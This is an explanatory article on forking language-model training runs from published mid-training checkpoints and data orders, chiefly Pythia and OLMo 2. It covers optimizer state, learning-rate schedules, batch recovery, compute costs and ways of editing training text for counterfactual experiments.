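# Forking language models from shared checkpoints with a recorded data order

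## What does it mean to fork a language model's training run?

A fork of a language model is a second training run that starts from a checkpoint (a saved state) of the first and continues with some of the text changed. The two runs are identical up to that step, called the branch point, and afterwards differ only in the text the researcher changed. If the resulting models behave differently by more than the ordinary noise between runs, the changed text is the likely cause. Forking requires checkpoints from the middle of training and a record of which text was used at each training step (the data order). Few developers publish both, but the research group EleutherAI does for its open Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) does for its open OLMo models.

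In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind. They took models that were 93% of the way through training, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training again. They could then compare each new model with the original, which had trained on the same text with its pronouns unchanged. Researchers can also use the data order without any new training. Because it shows when the original run reached each text, they can check how the model's predictions on that text changed at that moment.

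### How training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters. A mid-sized Pythia model has about 1.4 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

Language models are usually scored by log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text and measured in nats. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −0.22, and the mean is −1.07 nats per token. Values closer to zero are better. Small differences add up over a long text. A gain of 0.02 nats per token raises the typical probability of a token by only 2%, but it makes a 1,000-token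 document almost 500 million times as probable. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses nats to express how far one inserted document shifts a model.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of token sequences, computes the model's predictions on them, and calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the average error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps.

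The gradient from a single batch is noisy, so the training algorithm does not follow it directly. Pythia's algorithm, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t \qquad v_t = 0.95\,v_{t-1} + 0.05\,g_t^2$$

The optimizer then changes the weight by roughly $-\eta_t\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step. The averages $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the optimizer state. With the constants above, they cover about the last ten and twenty batches, respectively.

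The learning rate sets the size of the updates and changes on a schedule. In Pythia, it rises briefly at the start, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. OLMo 2 1B, AI2's model with about a billion parameters, has a separate last stage on selected data, called mid-training, during which the rate falls linearly to zero. Lowering the rate towards zero is called learning-rate annealing. Because the rate changes, the same text produces updates of very different sizes depending on where in the run a fork places it.

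The remaining factor in a training run is chance. A random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, determines the model's initial weights and how the data is shuffled. Anyone with the seed, the data and the code can reconstruct the order of the training text.

### What a restart has to restore

A researcher can use a model after loading only a checkpoint's weights. Continuing the training run as if it had never stopped also requires restoring the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place in the data. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025), a general recipe for such experiments, restores all of these before retraining on edited text.

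Each omission harms the fork in a different way. If the optimizer state is missing, Adam starts afresh, and on its first step both averages contain a single batch. The ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ is then plus or minus one for practically every weight, so each weight moves by the full learning rate however small its gradient was. The original run took no such step at that point. A wrong position in the learning-rate schedule is worse. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model has a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which its cosine schedule has lowered to about 0.000022 by 93% of the way through training. Restarting at the peak would make updates about nine times too large.

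Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences, so after 133,000 steps the run has used 133,000 × 1,024 = 136,192,000 sequences, and the restarted run has to begin with the next one. If it began anywhere else, it would repeat some text and skip other text, and those changes would mix with the intended one.

Ordinary fine-tuning, unlike a fork, takes the finished model, usually discards the old optimizer state, sets a new learning rate, and trains on new text. Nadkarni and colleagues contrast forking with work that continues training from the final checkpoint on selected documents, for instance to improve mathematical reasoning. That is a sensible way to improve a model, and it shows what extra training does to a finished one, but it does not show what the original training would have produced from different text. Fine-tuning also adds tokens, whereas a fork normally replaces them. Banaei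 and colleagues replace some of the official training text with their own documents, so that both runs process the same number of tokens.

### The counterfactual question

Forking a training run is a way to find out what the model would have been like if a particular part of its training text had been different. This question is counterfactual because the run happened only once, with the original text, so someone has to train the other version to answer it.

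Nadkarni and colleagues write this down compactly. Let $\mathcal{M}_s$ be the checkpoint at step $s$, and let $\mathcal{D}_{s+1},\dots,\mathcal{D}_{s+k}$ be the batches that followed it. Training $\mathcal{M}_s$ on those batches in order should lead to $\mathcal{M}_{s+k}$, the checkpoint the original run reached. Training it on an edited version leads to a counterfactual checkpoint, $\mathcal{M}^{\text{int}}_{s+k}$ (for "intervention"). If $\mathcal{F}$ is some measurement, such as accuracy on a set of questions, the effect of the edit is

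$$\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{M}^{\text{int}}_{s+k}) - \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{M}_{s+k}).$$

Nadkarni and colleagues point out that the edited text can have an effect in this sense without being the only cause of the behaviour, and that the behaviour may remain when the text is removed. If removing some documents lowers a model's accuracy on a fact from 90% to 70%, the documents contributed to that accuracy, and something else accounts for the rest.

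Comparing two existing models, one trained on a lot of some kind of text and one on little, does not isolate the effect of that text, because the models also differ in size, architecture, learning rate, how they split text into tokens, and the billions of other documents they were trained on. Holding the design fixed and changing only the dataset does not solve the problem. As Biderman and colleagues note, two datasets differ in many respects that nobody can control for, and earlier work had suggested that even the order of the data may affect how biased a model turns out. They also cite a study of how memorization grows with model size, which used the GPT-Neo models. The datasets and data orders of those models were not quite the same from one size to the next, so a trend across them may partly reflect those differences rather than size.

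Training two models from scratch with a single planned difference would answer the question properly, and there may be no substitute when the change runs through the whole dataset. Nadkarni and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which the researchers removed 30% of the pretraining data before training a new model. But this method is expensive, and removing that much data also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects. Repeating the runs adds to the expense. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training their suite with 25 different random seeds, to see how much chance alone contributes, would cost about $10 million. A fork avoids most of this expense because both models share the training done before the checkpoint.

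### Replay, fork and observation

A replay restarts training from the same checkpoint with nothing changed, including the batches and their order. Ideally it would end at exactly the original weights, but Nadkarni and colleagues found that even exact repeats gave somewhat different results, which they attribute to the way training divides its work among many processors. A replay is therefore mainly a test of the method. The spread among replays gives a noise floor, the difference to expect when there is no intended change. An effect smaller than that floor is not evidence that a change made a difference.

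Strictly speaking, a fork consists of a treated run, which uses the changed text, and a control run, which is otherwise identical. The two resulting models form a minimal pair. The original run can serve as the control if its developers published the later checkpoints. Banaei and colleagues trained only the treated model and used AI2's released run as the control. Experimenters can instead replay the original training on their own machines, which takes more compute but puts both runs on the same hardware and software. Nadkarni and colleagues did this and repeated both runs several times.

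Observing the original run requires no further training. The data order shows which text the model had trained on by each checkpoint. A passage used at step 80,500 of Pythia's training may have influenced the checkpoint at step 81,000, but cannot have influenced the one at step 80,000. If the model's predictions on that passage improve more between the two checkpoints than its predictions on similar passages the run had not reached by step 81,000, the difference is an estimate of the effect of training on the passage. The comparison is necessary because a model gets better at predicting most text as it trains.

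Knowing the data order does not guarantee a right answer, because the result also depends on what a researcher measures. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's order to test whether models memorize late text more than early text, and concluded that position made little difference. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges more study of training dynamics, later work with refined methods found that position does matter. Observation is also limited to the text that the run contained, at the places where it appeared. Biderman and colleagues wanted to study feminine pronouns in places where the original text did not have them, so they had to fork the run.

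### What a fork costs

The compute a fork needs depends on how much training it repeats. A full Pythia training run is 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens. The pronoun experiment repeated the last 21 billion tokens, which is about 10,000 steps, or 7% of the run.

A common rule of thumb turns tokens into computation: the number of arithmetic operations is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Roughly two operations per parameter and token go on the prediction, and four on the gradient. The rule agrees with a figure in Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, a study of how well models write instructions. They put a one-billion-parameter model with 200 billion tokens of training at around 10²¹ operations, and the rule gives 1.2 × 10²¹. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model it gives

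- full run: 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 3.0 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ operations
- last 21 billion tokens: 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 2.1 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

Biderman and colleagues report that the full run took 7,120 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. Seven per cent of that is about 500 processor hours, or around eight hours on the 64 chips used in the original run. University groups can often afford that much computing.

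The proportion is smaller for OLMo 2 1B. Its mid-training covers 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so rerunning all of mid-training repeats 1.2% of the total. Going by the checkpoint names that Chang and colleagues list, the first stage of OLMo 2 7B, the next larger model, had 928,646 steps and 3,896 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens a step. Some of the forks by Nadkarni and colleagues ran for only 150 of those steps.

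| Fork | Tokens repeated | Tokens in the original run | Share | Operations, fork | Operations, original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, end of training | 21 billion | 300 billion | 7% | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| OLMo 2 1B, all of mid-training | 50 billion | 4,050 billion | 1.2% | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10²² |
| OLMo 2 7B, 150 early steps | 0.63 billion | 3,896 billion (first stage) | 0.016% | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²³ |

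The operation counts use the round parameter numbers in the models' names, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Each count covers one run. If a control also has to be trained, the compute doubles, and repeats multiply it further, but the total stays small with forks this short. Five runs of 150 steps on the original text and five on an edited version come to 1,500 steps, which is under 0.2% of the first stage of OLMo 2 7B.

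The compute a fork needs depends on the distance from the branch point to the step at which the researcher measures, and hardly at all on how much text is changed. Banaei and colleagues altered only 0.135% of the tokens in mid-training, but they had to run the entire stage because they wanted to know how much of the effect remained at the end. Forking OLMo 2 7B at step 2,000 and training to step 2,150 takes very little compute, but the results describe the model at step 2,150. Measuring the same edit's effect at the end of that first stage would require training through the remaining 99.8% of it.

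## Which open model suites publish enough to be forked?

Many developers publish the weights of a finished model, and some also publish its training text. A fork needs more:

- Weights from the middle of the run. If only the final weights are available, there is no earlier branch point, and any further training is fine-tuning.
- The optimizer state that belongs to those weights. Without it, a researcher can still restart, but the later released checkpoints stop being a fair control, and the researcher has to train a control run with the same handicap.
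- The training text in tokenized form. Raw text is a poor substitute, because a small change in how a program splits or joins documents shifts the start of every later sequence.
- The data order. Without it, nobody can replay the run or tell which texts a checkpoint had already trained on. Two new runs on some other text would still be comparable with each other, but they would say little about how the original training would have gone.
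- The training code and configuration, which set the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the numerical precision. A wrong guess about any of these changes the updates.

Observing an existing run requires less than forking one, since it needs neither the optimizer state nor the training code. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues surveyed the available suites for public models and data, well-documented training, and checkpoints that a researcher could link to the exact data used up to that point. No existing suite met all these conditions. The model with the fewest checkpoints in each suite had one for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. The survey did not require optimizer states, which later became the hardest part of Pythia to obtain.

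### Pythia

EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. It trained each size twice, once on the Pile, an English dataset drawn from 22 sources, and once on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each version of the data, all eight sizes used the same batches in the same order, so a researcher needs to locate a passage only once to know its position for every size. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), however, excludes the 2.8-billion model from its analysis because that model's checkpoints might not match the recorded order.

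Each model has 154 checkpoints. One was saved before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 every 1,000 steps until the end.

For a long time, the optimizer states for most of those checkpoints were not publicly available. According to a copy of the project's README that the software index Ecosyste.ms made in March 2025, researchers could download only the states from the final step, which don't help anyone who wants to fork earlier, and had to email for the rest. The README gives their size and an expected lack of demand as the reasons. At four bytes per number, Adam's two averages for the 12-billion-parameter model take about 95 gigabytes per checkpoint, or nearly 15 terabytes for all 154.

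More recent pages describe a fuller release. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, a download page for the files in their original training format, lists optimizer states and the training configuration at all 154 steps. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned guide from 2026, reports that sampled files also contain the scheduler position and random-number generator states. But it describes coverage as inconsistent across the suite, so anyone planning a fork should first check the files for the exact model and step.

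#### Recovering a batch from the index files

EleutherAI supplies the tokenized Pile as one very large file of token numbers, with an index showing where each document starts. Smaller index files define the order. EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds* describes three of these for each random seed: a document index, a sample index and a shuffle index. Together they work as a chain of lookups:

1. Number the sequences of the run from zero. Training step $s$ uses positions $1024(s-1)$ to $1024s-1$, so step 3,000 uses positions 3,070,976 to 3,071,999.
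2. Look up a position in the shuffle index. The entry there is the number of a packed sequence.
3. Look up that number in the sample index, which gives the place in the document list where the sequence begins and how far into the document.
4. Use the document index to find which document that is, then read tokens from the large file, continuing into the next document if necessary.

Most researchers can use EleutherAI's batch viewer for these steps. The script takes a first and last training iteration and saves the sequences used between them. The README recommends downloading the tokenized files instead of tokenizing the Pile again, because the downloaded files are guaranteed to be in the original order. Joining them into one file takes more than a day. Pietro Lesci also offers the deduplicated data, already in training order, on his Hugging Face account, pietrolesci. Researchers can search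 this version by batch number without downloading all of it.

Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. Batch numbers start at zero in the batch viewer and Lesci's files, so the checkpoint at step 1,000 has trained on batches 0 to 999, and batch 1,000 can affect only later checkpoints. Each stored sequence has 2,049 tokens, one more than the model's 2,048-token context, because the last token in the context needs a next token as its prediction target.

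The documentation is inconsistent about whether an end-of-document token separates the documents. An older copy of the README, which Ecosyste.ms made in March 2024, describes one. Lesci and colleagues write that the packed sequences contain no such token and that the model can use text from one document when predicting the next. A researcher who inserts new documents has to match the original format, or the fork will change the formatting as well as the text. Reading a few recovered batches should show which format was used.

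#### Extra seeds and old versions

The original Pythia models all use seed 1234. EleutherAI later added PolyPythias, a set of 45 runs at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Each seed has its own data-order files. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists optimizer states at all 154 checkpoints for one of these runs. At 160 million parameters, EleutherAI also offers variants that change only the data order or only the initial weights. These runs indicate roughly how much two models differ by chance, although runs that start from different weights can normally diverge more than two forks from the same checkpoint.

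EleutherAI retrained the first Pythia release to remove inconsistencies, and the old models remain available with "v0" in their names. Three of those, at 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, used batches of about 4 million tokens and ran for 71,500 steps. The step numbers in their checkpoint labels are doubled to match the other models by token count, so "step1000" is step 500. According to EleutherAI's documentation page *Pythia-70M*, the old 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models lowered the learning rate to zero, while the current ones stop at a tenth of the peak. A fork that resumed a v0 checkpoint with the current configuration would use the wrong settings.

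According to the unsigned guide, the repositories named for the standard 14- and 31-million-parameter models held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until February 2026. Earlier comparisons between those models and the nine new seeds therefore varied the dataset as well as the seed.

### The second pass over the deduplicated Pile

Every Pythia run covers about 300 billion tokens, but the suite's two datasets differ in length. The standard Pile has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, so the standard models never train on roughly the last tenth of it. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion, so its models begin a second pass about two-thirds of the way through training and complete about 1.5 passes in total.

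Lesci and colleagues treat step 95,000 as the end of the first pass, but dividing 207 billion tokens by the batch size gives about 98,700 steps. The boundary is therefore approximate, and it is safer to exclude the few thousand steps around it from an analysis.

After the first pass through the data, no unseen training documents remain for comparison. The model has already trained once on any passage it sees at step 110,000, so any improvement reflects a second exposure on top of what remains of the first. The only clean comparison left is text that EleutherAI kept out of training. Lesci and colleagues therefore base their main results on the first 95,000 steps.

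A researcher has to search for the document itself to reliably find the earlier exposure. Searching for exact sequences can miss it, because the second pass contains the same documents but the program may pack them into different sequences, with different neighbours and starting points.

The standard models don't make a second pass over their training data, but that data contains duplicates. A passage that appears at step 80,500 might also have appeared, nearly word for word, at step 12,000. For most memorization work, the first pass of a deduplicated model is better. EleutherAI removed documents by approximate matching with a similarity threshold of 0.87, so looser copies can remain in the deduplicated data.

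To study the effects of repeated data, Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints from shortly before and shortly after the start of the second pass through the training data. They found no evidence that the second pass lowered benchmark scores. The repetition also affects how to interpret their pronoun experiment. That fork used models trained on deduplicated data and started well into the second pass, so the models had already seen the same documents with the original pronouns.

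### OLMo 2

AI2 has released both the pretraining and the mid-training data for OLMo 2, and a seed determines the order. In general, the program cuts the text into numbered chunks, uses the seed to shuffle the numbers, and then takes the chunks in the shuffled order. With six chunks and two per batch, a shuffle of 3, 0, 5, 1, 4, 2 puts chunks 3 and 0 in the first batch, 5 and 1 in the second, and 4 and 2 in the third. Running the same code with the same seed on the same files reproduces this order. If a file is missing or the files are in a different order, the numbers refer to different text, even if the shuffle is correct.

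The mid-training of OLMo 2 1B has 23,852 steps of 512 chunks each, 12,212,224 in all. If positions in the shuffled list are numbered from zero, step 10,000 uses positions 5,119,488 to 5,119,999. Each chunk has 4,096 tokens, so a batch contains 2,097,152 tokens, as many as in Pythia. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the whole order for their randomized experiment and checked samples of the unchanged text before training and each time they resumed it.

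AI2 has released the checkpoint from just before mid-training, with its optimizer state, and three complete mid-training runs that start from it, with seeds 42, 666 and 42069. The runs with seeds 42 and 42069 use the same data in a different order, so the difference between them shows how much the order alone can change the result. Both runs have 24 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps and one at the end.

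It is less clear whether the checkpoints saved during mid-training include optimizer states. If they do not, a researcher who wants to change text in the second half of the stage has to replay the first half, about 25 billion tokens, from the start of the stage to recover the optimizer state. Forks are also possible in the much longer first stage, at least from the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints that Nadkarni and colleagues used.

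### Other open projects

The Pythia README lists later projects that Pythia inspired, including OLMo and the Amber and K2-65B models from LLM360, which promotes fully open language models. More recent candidates are OLMo 3, AI2's successor to OLMo 2; Marin, a project that develops its models in public; Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions; and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face. EleutherAI also provides optimizer states for its *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, which it built to test whether filtering the training data can keep dangerous technical knowledge out of a model.

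A suite labelled "fully open" may still lack what forking requires. The label usually means that the weights, data and code are public, but a project can meet that standard without storing optimizer states from the middle of training or providing a way to list the tokens in a particular batch. In the table, "not confirmed" marks a point to check in the project's repository before planning an experiment.

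| Suite | Sizes | Checkpoints | Optimizer states | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (two datasets) | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 154 per model: powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 | All steps for the standard 1B; full coverage of other sizes not confirmed | Shuffled token files and batch viewer |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, nine extra seeds each | Same 154 steps | All steps for 31M seed 7; others not confirmed | Index files for each seed |
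| OLMo 2 1B, mid-training | 1B, three seeds | Every 1,000 steps for seeds 42 and 42069; seed 666 not confirmed | Starting checkpoint; later ones not confirmed | Reconstructed from the seed |
| OLMo 2 7B, first stage | 7B | Spacing not confirmed | Some checkpoints; full coverage not confirmed | Original batches recovered for forks |
| Deep Ignorance | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Released; steps not confirmed | Not confirmed |
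| OLMo 3, Amber, K2-65B, Marin, Apertus, SmolLM3 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

### Checkpoint spacing as a limit

Pythia's data order is known for every step, but its regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens (1,024,000 sequences). The effect of a passage at step 80,001 can first be measured 999 steps later, after the model has had time to forget some of it, while the effect of a passage at step 81,000 can be measured immediately. Lesci and colleagues handle this by treating all 1,000 batches between two checkpoints as one group, so their estimate averages over recent and less recent text.

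OLMo 2 1B also has checkpoints 1,000 steps apart during mid-training, where the delay averaged 495 steps for the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted. Mid-training is short, so 1,000 steps is about 4% of it, compared with 0.7% of a full Pythia run.

Widely spaced checkpoints are most troublesome early in training, when a model can gain or lose an ability within a few hundred steps. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, had this problem with a test in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For a while early in training, the model does worse than chance. The released suite has checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, too few to show the shape of the dip, so they retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch for 10,000 steps. They saved it every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step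 3,000, and every 200 after that. The lowest point came at step 2,850.

Their run has the same architecture as the original and uses the deduplicated Pile, but it is a new run with its own seed and data order, so it is not a fork. Its loss on held-out text differed from the original model's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. We can reasonably expect a similar dip in the original model, but the minimum could well fall at a different step. Pythia's recorded order also can't show which text preceded the dip in the new run.

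A replay from the released checkpoint at step 2,000 would have stayed closer to the original. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps until step 3,000 would take only 1,000 steps of training, and the recorded data order would still apply. But the replay requires that model's optimizer state at step 2,000, and it would miss anything that happened before then.

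## How is a fork built, step by step?

Before restarting a run, a researcher must decide which behaviour to measure, which documents might contribute to it, and how to change them. Nadkarni and colleagues write each decision as a function. They number the checkpoints $\mathcal{M}_1,\dots,\mathcal{M}_T$ and use $\mathcal{D}_t$ for all the text used in training between $\mathcal{M}_{t-1}$ and $\mathcal{M}_t$, which usually covers hundreds of training steps. A test set $\mathcal{E}$ contains questions $x_i$ with their correct answers $y_i$.

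### Choosing the items, the documents and the edit

The selection function $f_{\text{sel}}$ picks the test items on which the model shows the behaviour at checkpoint $t$:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{target}} = \{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{E} : f_{\text{sel}}((x_i,y_i),\mathcal{M},t)=1\}.$$

Suppose $x$ is "The capital city of Greece is" and $y$ is "Athens". In the experiments on factual knowledge, $f_{\text{sel}}$ is 1 if the model got the item wrong at every checkpoint before $t$, right at $t$, and right at every later checkpoint up to a fixed limit. The limit was step 10,000 for OLMo 2 1B and step 30,000 for the 7B model. Requiring later success removes many lucky guesses. A researcher can choose $t$ to suit the stage of training under study, or take the checkpoint where the most items qualify. The number of items matters because one target set had only 47 questions, so a single answer moved the accuracy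 by about two percentage points.

The selected questions still include some that the model got right by luck. When Nadkarni and colleagues reran the 7B model on unchanged text, it answered about 85% of its selected questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the run used for the selection had answered all of them. A treated run that scored 85% would therefore show no effect, so the right comparison is a replay on unchanged text, scored on the same questions.

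The matching function $g_{\text{match}}(d,(x_i,y_i))$ is 1 if document $d$ seems relevant to an item. A document belongs to the set to be changed if it matches at least one target item:

$$f_{\text{match}}(d,\mathcal{E}^{\text{target}})=\bigvee_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{E}^{\text{target}}} g_{\text{match}}(d,(x_i,y_i)).$$

For the Greek example, a simple rule is that $d$ contains both "Greece" and "Athens". Exam questions often have no such pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents for each question with BM25, which scores shared keywords, or with DPR, which compares numerical representations of the texts. They took the top 1,000 for each question.

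$\mathcal{D}_t$ can contain millions of documents, so the matching has to use little compute per document, which makes it error-prone. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge a sample of the matches. Depending on the test and the method, between 10% and 61% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-5's judgments agreed only moderately with a human's. Removing the matches therefore removes much irrelevant text too, and leaves behind any relevant documents the search missed. If the effect is weak, poor matching is one possible reason.

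The intervention function $g_{\text{int}}$ turns a matched document into its replacement and may use the rest of the training data to do so. The complete edit, $f_{\text{int}}$, applies $g_{\text{int}}$ to a document when $f_{\text{match}}$ is 1 and leaves the document unchanged when $f_{\text{match}}$ is 0.

The researcher applies $f_{\text{int}}$ to every document in $\mathcal{D}_t$ to produce the edited text $\mathcal{D}^{\text{int}}_t$. They then load $\mathcal{M}_{t-1}$ with its optimizer state and train it on $\mathcal{D}^{\text{int}}_t$ in the original order. Finally, they compare the resulting model, $\mathcal{M}^{\text{int}}_t$, with $\mathcal{M}_t$ on the target items.

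To suppress a fact, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the matching documents in $\mathcal{D}_t$ with unrelated ones from $\mathcal{D}_{t+1}$. To promote a fact the model would normally learn one checkpoint later, they moved matching documents from $\mathcal{D}_{t+1}$ into $\mathcal{D}_t$. The borrowed documents are natural text that the model has not reached yet. This method suits a fork that ends at $\mathcal{M}_t$, but if training continued through $\mathcal{D}_{t+1}$, the model would train on the borrowed documents a second time unless someone removed them there.

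The released checkpoints may be too far apart for a small experiment, but replaying part of the original training can produce new ones. Nadkarni and colleagues resumed OLMo 2 7B from steps 2,000 and 3,000 and trained it on the original text for 150 steps each time. They also retrained the 1B model from the beginning for 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps.

### Side effects of different changes

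Editing a few tokens preserves a document's subject and style, which makes the result easier to interpret, but the change may be too small to have a measurable effect. Replacing whole documents is a stronger change, but it also removes everything else those documents contained. Inserting invented text gives the most control over what the model could have known beforehand. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained forks of Pythia and OLMo 2 on text about invented creatures and their habits to see whether the models would extend a habit from one creature to its close relatives.

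| Change | Example | Share of tokens | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tokens | Pronoun swaps near stereotyped professions (Nadkarni and colleagues) | 0.4–0.7% | Frequency of a few very common words |
| Swapping some documents | Documents naming both halves of a fact (Nadkarni and colleagues) | 1–9% | Other information in those documents |
| Removing every mention | Documents naming either half (Nadkarni and colleagues) | 28–53% | Subjects, vocabulary and much of the general text |
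| Inserting real documents | Scientific papers and web pages in mid-training (Banaei and colleagues) | 0.135% | Balance between sources; the displaced text is lost |
| Inserting invented facts | Made-up creatures in every batch (Sobotka and colleagues) | About 2–4% | Facts recur far more densely than in natural text |

The share of tokens changed is a poor guide to how much an edit disturbs the data. Nadkarni and colleagues altered 0.6% of the tokens in one pronoun experiment and replaced 6.1% in one document swap, yet the pronoun edit shifted the overall token frequencies more. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.021 for the pronoun edit and 0.011 for the swap. Pronoun edits all shift the frequencies of the same few words in the same direction, whereas a swapped document shares most of its common words with its replacement. The program that edited the pronouns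 had to parse each sentence, because "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

When documents are swapped, it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from losing a fact or losing its subject area. Nadkarni and colleagues tested this by choosing replacements that expressed the same kind of relation between other things, such as another country and its capital. These had a similar effect to unrelated replacements, which suggests that the effect came from losing the specific pair of names.

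### Fitting new text into old windows

Adding the new documents without removing old ones would make the treated run either take more steps than the control or drop some text at the end. Adding them before packing would also shift every later sequence and could change the shuffle, so the two runs would soon be training on different batches.

Substitution avoids this by keeping every position and the total token count fixed. However, the measured effect is then the effect of the new text minus the effect of the text it displaced. Banaei and colleagues had this problem with edited Wikipedia pages. An audit after training showed that some displaced chunks held the original versions of pages they were testing, so the control run had trained on those versions and the treated run had not. Where this matters, a researcher can put neutral text in the same slots of the control run, so that both runs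 lose the same documents.

Models train on fixed-length windows of tokens, and documents rarely fit them exactly. Nadkarni and colleagues had millions of documents to choose from and found a replacement of exactly the same length for over 96% of those they removed. When a replacement was a few tokens too long, they shifted the rest of the window to the right and cut off whatever ran past its end.

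Banaei and colleagues wanted to insert particular documents, so they could not choose them by length. They gave each document of $n$ tokens $\lceil n/4096\rceil$ consecutive windows and filled the leftover space with text from the last window replaced. For example, a 5,000-token paper takes two windows, or 8,192 positions, which leaves 3,192 for the old text. Over the whole experiment, the affected windows held 98.6 million tokens, of which 67.3 million were new. Each inserted document began at the start of a window, both in training and in later scoring. Ordinary training documents can begin anywhere in a window, so this alignment probably makes an inserted document easier to detect.

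Banaei and colleagues got the replacements into the right steps without changing AI2's data loader. They first worked out the official data order and then the order in which the loader would read a new set of files. They wrote each official or substituted chunk into the slot that the loader would reach at the right step.

In Pythia, a document can run over the end of one packed sequence into the next. The program shuffles sequences after packing, so removing a document can require finding two pieces that may be tens of thousands of steps apart. If the model can use one document as context for the next in the same window, an edit also slightly changes the gradient for the unedited text that follows it.

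### The learning rate after the branch point

Keeping the original schedule shows what this run would have produced with different text. It is the only choice that lets the released checkpoints serve as a control, and Nadkarni and colleagues used it throughout.

Some researchers instead hold the learning rate at its value in the checkpoint. This is simpler and makes little difference over a short fork. Pythia's cosine schedule lowers the rate from about 76% of its peak at step 50,000 to 67% at step 60,000, so a constant rate would make the last updates of a fork between those steps about 14% larger than the original ones. Sobotka and colleagues held the rate constant for 10,000 steps in most of their experiments. Researchers can use this approach to test how a model at a given stage of training responds to some text under steady conditions.

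Their forks also differed from the original training in batch size, which mattered more. To save compute, they used batches of 32 sequences, whereas Pythia had used 1,024. For the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences contained invented facts. The full 10,000 steps cover only as much of the original text as about 293 ordinary Pythia steps. The model therefore made far more updates per token, at a learning rate intended for large batches. These forks can be compared with one another, but they can't be used to estimate what Pythia would have become. In a repeat at the original batch size, the 160-million-parameter model showed the same pattern of results but learned the invented facts more slowly, partly because those facts made up only about 0.1% of the tokens.

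If the same text has a larger effect at step 20,000 than at step 120,000, the model may have become less receptive, or the learning rate may simply have fallen. Sobotka and colleagues used the same learning rate at every branch point, 0.0003 for Pythia 160M, to isolate the effect of the model's maturity. But the original schedule ends at a tenth of its peak rate, so a rate suited to the middle of training is a sudden and unnatural increase for a late checkpoint.

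#### Annealing to zero

Lowering the learning rate to zero shows what finished model this text would lead to, which is a more practical question. Developers usually release models after annealing, and an effect visible at a high rate might shrink or grow by the end of annealing.

Banaei and colleagues followed the official mid-training schedule, in which the learning rate starts at about 0.000074 and falls linearly to zero, with no warm-up (a gradual rise at the start). They inserted the first chunk at update 240 and the last at update 23,614, when the rate was about a hundredth of what it had been for the first. Early documents therefore received much larger updates, but the model had longer to forget them, and a score taken only at the end cannot separate the two effects. AI2's trainer brought the rate to zero slightly early, so any text placed in the last 11 updates would have had no effect.

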